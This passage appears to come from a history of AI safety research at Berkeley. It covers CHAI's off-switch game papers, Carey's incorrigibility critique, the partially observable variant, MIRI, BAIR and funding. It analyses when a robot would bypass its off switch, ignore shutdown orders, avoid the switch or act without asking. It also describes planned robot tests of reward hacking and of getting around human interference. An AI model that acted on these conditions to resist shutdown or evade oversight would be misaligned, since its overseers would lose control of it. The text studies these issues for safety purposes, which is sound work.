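In November 2016 the same four researchers applied this approach to Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the human would value it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

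Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

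If the human never errs, deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because the human stops the action in the 40 percent of cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The proof works like the one showing that free information never hurts a decision-maker who knows how to use it.

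Waiting is better for the robot because the human's choice depends on what the action is worth. If lightning hit the off switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. In their 2015 corrigibility paper, MIRI and Armstrong had tried to change a robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. At best this produced a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

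Human error weakens the robot's reason to defer. In the example, deferring beats acting only if e, the chance that the human is wrong, is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the robot does harm if it acts at once. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the chance that the action is good rises to 0.9, e must be below 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought robots were sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that overrates its own judgment will also refuse to defer to competent adults.

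Their own model of error made mistakes rarer as the stakes rose, which is a more favorable assumption than a fixed e. In that model, someone who chooses wrongly 27 percent of the time when 10 is at stake does so about once in 22,000 times when 100 is at stake. People may well be more careful with large decisions, but the decision to shut down a very capable system could be both important and hard to understand. In 2017, other researchers reworked the game without this model of error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*.

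Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. An overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one gets little done, and the loss is greater when the robot has more options. The researchers also acknowledged that in their game the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision about the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

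### When the robot is wrong about its own objective

A robot that is wrongly certain that an action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 − 10e from asking, so it has no reason to ask. The theorem doesn't cover this robot, because it requires the robot to consider the action's true value possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), which had support from MIRI, bases a criticism on this case.

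In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human gains 2 from a certain action if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. It then takes the action and ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that obeying would deprive the human of that gain. The error coincides with a θ of 1 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. The best possible outcome is worth only 2, so the human can expect to lose overall whatever instructions he or she gives.

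Forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders helps, because the human can then get 0.9 on average by asking for a safer action, worth 1, and switching off any robot that doesn't comply. But a faulty robot will avoid situations where the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. Carey also tried a reward that exactly offsets what the robot loses by shutting down. This worked if avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but failed if it left the robot slightly better off, for instance because it could reuse the switch's parts.

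Smitha Milli and colleagues at CHAI proposed a partial answer in May 2017, before Carey's paper appeared. They suggested that a robot should obey for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying if it doesn't. Carey replied that some errors in the model would pass this test. For example, a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one will predict the human perfectly and may then choose the bad one every time.

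Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named faulty models as a subject for future work. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch of CHAI and David Krueger cited Carey's result without disputing it. The two sides were closer than the title of Carey's paper suggests, since Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe a suitable system within CHAI's framework. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program was wrong. That seems right, because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and a proof that assumes they haven't can't replace that switch. A donor who writes as Larks reached a similar view in *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, praising the center's papers but doubting that they showed corrigibility arising "naturally",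 at least in the strength needed.

Some of the center's supporters claimed more than its researchers had proved. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, credits CHAI with proving that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning leads to systems "necessarily deferential to humans". The theorem holds when the human is rational and the robot has the right model, and the original paper also gave conditions under which the robot would not defer.

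### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a CHAI paper with Russell as a co-author, drops that assumption and shows that a robot can then have good reason not to defer, even if its model is correct and the human is rational.

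In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

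If the assistant always asks first, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. The user refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This strategy is worth 1 overall. Running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code is worth 7/4, because the assistant gains the +3 from legacy code on version 1.0 that the user would have turned down.

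One possible solution is for the assistant to tell the user which type of code it has. The user could then run the code only in the two good cases, which is worth 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal if an assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But they also found that limited communication can make an assistant defer less, as can giving the human more information. A system much more capable than people might know far more than it could explain to them. They also cited Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, who showed in 2022 that the original result holds only if asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. In the earlier example with a perfect human, the robot would stop asking if doing so reduced the payoff by more than 4.

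In the file example, the assistant helps the user by not asking. This result becomes dangerous when combined with Carey's, because if people let an assistant act without asking when it has more information than they do, they lose a chance to notice that it has the wrong objective.

### CHAI after its launch

CHAI held its first annual workshop on May 5 and 6, 2017, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Critch, who had been on leave from MIRI to help launch the center, became its first research scientist in March 2018. The next month Rohin Shah, a doctoral student there, made public a weekly newsletter on AI alignment that had begun as internal emails. By the 2020–21 academic year, according to Founders Pledge, CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students, and former members had gone to Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Hadfield-Menell became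 a professor at MIT, and Shah went to DeepMind.

Open Philanthropy remained the main funder. It added $200,000 in 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and in 2021 it renewed its support with a five-year grant, which stood at $11,955,246 after a revision in April 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, roughly a third of the $7 million Russell had hoped to reach. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Open Philanthropy's total by June 2022 at more than $17.1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000 by then, and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy provided about 95 percent of the money from these three sources. Founders Pledge also recommended the center to donors, but it relied on the expertise of current and former Open Philanthropy staff, so its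 endorsement adds little independent evidence of CHAI's standing.

The five-year renewal runs to about 2026. CHAI's website was still online that year, but the only progress report in its menu covered May 2022 to May 2023.

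## MIRI in the city and BAIR on campus

MIRI was working on AI safety in Berkeley before the university had a group for it. According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people. By 2003 Yudkowsky had realized that aligning such machines with human values would be a problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013.

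At the end of June 2013, MIRI left a cramped office on the outskirts of the city for the third floor of 2030 Addison Street, two blocks from campus, which it shared with its offshoot, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). MIRI told supporters in a notice that the move would make it easier to meet Berkeley's professors and students, and that the university ranked first in the world in mathematical logic. It didn't mention computer science. MIRI's research was mostly mathematics, and the university had no AI safety center for it to move closer to.

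The contact MIRI hoped for came mainly through Russell. On September 12, 2014, five months after the op-ed, Nick Bostrom spoke about his book *Superintelligence* in a 150-seat auditorium on campus. MIRI had arranged the talk. According to MIRI's *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley*, Russell was to introduce him and had already written a blurb for the book. C-SPAN's BookTV filmed the event. The Future of Humanity Institute listed MIRI as the host and the talk as the last stop on Bostrom's American tour, the day after one at Google's headquarters.

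### Twenty-two days in 2016

MIRI's largest effort to bring academics to its office was a colloquium it ran with the Future of Humanity Institute from May 27 to June 17, 2016. More than 50 people came from 25 institutions, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*, though only about 15 were there on an average day. They heard 17 talks and held four weekend workshops. The busiest workshop was on preference specification, the problem of telling a system what people want. This was also the subject closest to Russell's work.

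Russell gave the opening talk, "AI: The Story So Far", using the slides that list his replies to skeptics. On June 8 Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented the off-switch game, five months before the paper came out. The game and the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning prompted much discussion, and two visiting researchers, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, led sessions on the theory behind that paper. CHAI's first ideas therefore received some of their earliest outside scrutiny in MIRI's office, before CHAI existed.

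Bart Selman of Cornell and Michael Wellman of Michigan also spoke. Ten weeks after the colloquium ended, Berkeley announced CHAI with both among its investigators. Russell had probably approached them before the colloquium, since that is very little time to assemble a center and a grant of more than $5 million. The colloquium is therefore better evidence of who was in his circle by mid-2016 than of how he recruited them.

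It also drew few speakers from the campus, even though the campus was a short walk away. MIRI's list of the 17 talks includes three speakers from UC Berkeley (Russell, his student Hadfield-Menell, and Paul Christiano) and only two from MIRI. The others came from places such as Oregon State, Stanford, Oxford and IBM, so the event did more to bring together researchers from different institutions than to connect MIRI with the nearby department.

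### Proofs about programs, and learning from people

MIRI and CHAI worked on related problems with very different methods. The abstracts in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* include a good example of each approach.

Andrew Critch, then a MIRI research fellow, spoke about two computer programs that can read each other's source code before they play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each program scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other program does, so two programs that reason this way score 1 each. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects if the opponent's code has even one extra space.

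Critch built on an alternative, a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and cooperates if it finds one. When two such programs meet, the reasoning seems circular, because each one's choice depends on the other's. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this. It says that if a logic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will then cooperate too, so the statement is true. The logic can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and both score 3. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so the searcher defects as well and loses nothing. Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof. Critch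 proved a version for programs that must stop searching at some point, as real programs must.

Critch's problem involves only programs, whose goals are fixed and whose code contains everything that matters about them. Hadfield-Menell's game includes a human, whose wishes the robot has to learn. MIRI was asking what sound reasoning would look like in a machine of almost any design, while CHAI was asking what a machine could learn from people. It was easier to interest machine learning researchers in CHAI's question because they already had a literature on learning from behavior and robots to use in experiments.

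The two groups still had much in common. Hadfield-Menell used MIRI's term "corrigible" in the title of his talk, and both groups worked with idealized agents. MIRI's interests also extended beyond logic. At the same colloquium, Jessica Taylor presented a new MIRI project on how to align advanced systems if people build them with methods like current machine learning.

### Christiano and Critch

Christiano, whose colloquium talk was on training an aligned reinforcement learning agent, was still a Berkeley doctoral student and was not on the staff of MIRI or CHAI. His thesis concerned online learning that resists manipulation, and he had also worked on AI Impacts with MIRI's Katja Grace. He finished his doctorate in 2017, joined OpenAI, and that year co-wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which came from OpenAI and DeepMind rather than Berkeley. The paper describes a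 method in which people repeatedly choose the better of two clips of a system's behavior, and the system learns a reward from their choices. The method became a standard way to train chatbots.

Critch had closer ties to both places. MATS's *Andrew Critch*, a short biography from a training program for safety researchers, records that he earned his doctorate in algebraic geometry at Berkeley, co-founded CFAR, and worked at MIRI and as a trader at Jane Street. During his leave from MIRI, he helped launch CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risks. He is the clearest example of how MIRI helped the university, in his case by providing a mathematician who already knew the subject and was free to help set up a center.

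MIRI has since largely left technical research, and in 2026 it campaigns for an international halt to developing superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and Open Philanthropy's main backer, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

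### When BAIR began

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) is the university's general AI laboratory, covering computer vision, machine learning, language, planning and robotics. It was founded before 2017, the date usually given. On October 11, 2016, Huawei (2016) announced a $1 million fund for AI research at Berkeley and described BAIR as "newly founded". The lab already had more than two dozen faculty members and over a hundred graduate students.

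The later date probably comes from BAIR's X account and blog. The account dates from July 2017, and the blog started at about the same time with *Learning to Reason with Neural Module Networks*, a post on answering questions about pictures.

BAIR could be both new and large because it had a predecessor, the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center. The center developed Caffe, a widely used program for building neural networks, and released it in 2014. At some point Caffe's developers replaced the center's name with BAIR's throughout the project and noted that BAIR was its successor. The best date for BAIR is therefore 2016, though much of it had existed under another name for years.

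BAIR's leaders came from computer vision. Trevor Darrell, who had led the earlier center, founded BAIR, according to a biography from the Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference. Facebook AI (2019) lists Jitendra Malik as a founding director. He was also a research director at Facebook that year.

Companies were interested from the start. Siemens, Samsung, Huawei, Intel and Amazon had sent people to a retreat held by the older center. Huawei funded work on deep learning, reinforcement learning, machine learning, language and vision. In 2019 the lab set up the BAIR Open Research Commons, whose member companies pay fees and work with students on joint projects. By late 2020, according to BAIR, the participants included Alibaba, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, and they had committed money for more than twenty projects. Facebook alone planned up to eight projects a year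 for five years. The program called for open publication, and companies and the university shared the intellectual property equally. Most of this came too late to explain anything that happened by 2017, but it shows how closely BAIR worked with companies.

### A general laboratory

Safety was only part of BAIR's research. According to Robohub's *BAIR Blog*, the lab described three themes as cutting across its fields: "human-compatible AI", deep learning that combines several kinds of data, and links between AI and other disciplines. Huawei's announcement, six weeks after Berkeley launched CHAI, also uses the phrase "human-compatible AI", so the lab had adopted the subject quickly. But only three of CHAI's original investigators were Berkeley computer scientists, when BAIR had more than two dozen faculty members.

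Some of Berkeley's faculty thought the attention to humanlike AI was misplaced. Michael Jordan, one of the most influential researchers in machine learning, published an essay called "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" in spring 2018. Wright (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, shared it on the Computing Community Consortium's blog that May.

Jordan began with an ultrasound scan of his unborn child that showed white spots around the heart. Doctors took these as a sign of Down syndrome, and a geneticist offered a further test that carried a small risk of killing the fetus. Jordan, also a statistician, looked up the study that linked the spots to Down syndrome and found that it had used a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that the spots were noise that the newer machine could pick up. The geneticist told him that diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived.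 He and his wife declined the test, and the baby was healthy, but he thought that other parents had been given the same bad advice and that some babies had died needlessly.

Jordan concluded that society was building large systems out of data, computers and people without an engineering discipline to make them safe. He thought building machines to imitate human intelligence was neither close to success nor the best way to solve that problem.

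The ultrasound story fits the 2015 research priorities document surprisingly well, because the rule was sound for the machine it came from and failed once its assumption about the machine was no longer true. Jordan and Russell agreed that a system can do harm while working as designed. They disagreed about whether humanlike AI was near or important enough to deserve special attention, and Jordan's essay does not address Russell's argument about what a very capable machine would do with the wrong objective. His view that such machines were a long way off has held up less well than his warning about medical statistics. The essay doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed with him, but it does show that two researchers of similar standing in the same department could set quite different priorities for their field.

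### What safety researchers got from BAIR

People were the main connection between BAIR and CHAI. The robotics researchers Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan belonged to both, so a student could work on value alignment with either of them and still have an adviser whom any robotics department would recognize.

Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley after a master's degree at MIT under Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, who work on robot planning. CHAI's *Spotlights* describes his research as having turned toward AI safety at Berkeley, where Dragan, Abbeel and Russell jointly advised him. He was only one student, but he was the lead author of CHAI's first two papers, and the center might not have had much to launch with if he had stayed with planning.

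BAIR's blog also published safety research alongside the lab's other work. One post described a household robot that breaks things because its reward doesn't mention them, while others covered robots' sense of touch, gene expression and microscopes. A reader who came for the robots would have seen value alignment presented as one more research problem. The effect on readers is hard to measure, but this was close to what Open Philanthropy had hoped for when it funded CHAI.

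### Testing the problem on real robots

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy began funding safety research at Berkeley outside CHAI's grant. According to its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,450,016 over four years for a project led by Dragan and Sergey Levine, a robot learning specialist who was not one of CHAI's original investigators. Each professor would spend about a fifth of their time on the project, and four graduate students would help. Open Philanthropy wanted to draw top researchers into the field and create a route into it for younger ones. The grant came to about $360,000 a year, a third of the annual amount of CHAI's launch grant.

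*An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, a proposal by Levine and Dragan, argued that the number of ways to satisfy a badly written objective may grow exponentially as a robot's surroundings get more complex. If so, a toy simulation will miss most of them, and researchers need to study real robots that keep learning in physical environments.

The researchers planned to give robots tasks that could be completed in a way that defeated their purpose. For example, delivering a container of liquid might be easier if the robot poured the liquid out first. In other tests, a person would stop the robot or guide its arm while it worked, and the researchers would watch whether it learned to get around the interference, how long that took, and whether an observer could tell. They also wanted to study how untrained people try to correct a robot, including their words and gestures, and use that to design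 better controls.

In one of Levine's earlier experiments, a robot learning to grasp objects came to overwhelmingly prefer rubber erasers because it had found a way to pick them up early on. The robot chose its own practice, so its early success shaped the data it learned from. Its objective was not badly written, so the problem had a different source from the one in Russell's examples, and a theorist who assumed that the robot optimizes its objective perfectly would have missed it.

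The plan's weak point is that a laboratory robot may reveal little about a far more capable machine. A robot arm that never learns to dodge a restraining hand may be too limited to connect the hand with its lost reward. Levine and Dragan partly conceded this, but argued that the experimental methods would remain useful even if the particular findings did not. Some of the money probably also went to work that Levine would have done anyway, because he had published on inverse reinforcement learning since 2010 and was already studying robots' uncertainty. The tests of human oversight were less likely to have happened without the funding.

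A second grant followed in November 2018. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* records $1,145,000 over three years for Abbeel and another machine learning researcher, Aviv Tamar. The grant was for research on how generative models, which learn to produce data like their training examples, could make AI systems more robust and easier to interpret. The two grants totaled about $2.6 million, nearly half the size of CHAI's launch grant.
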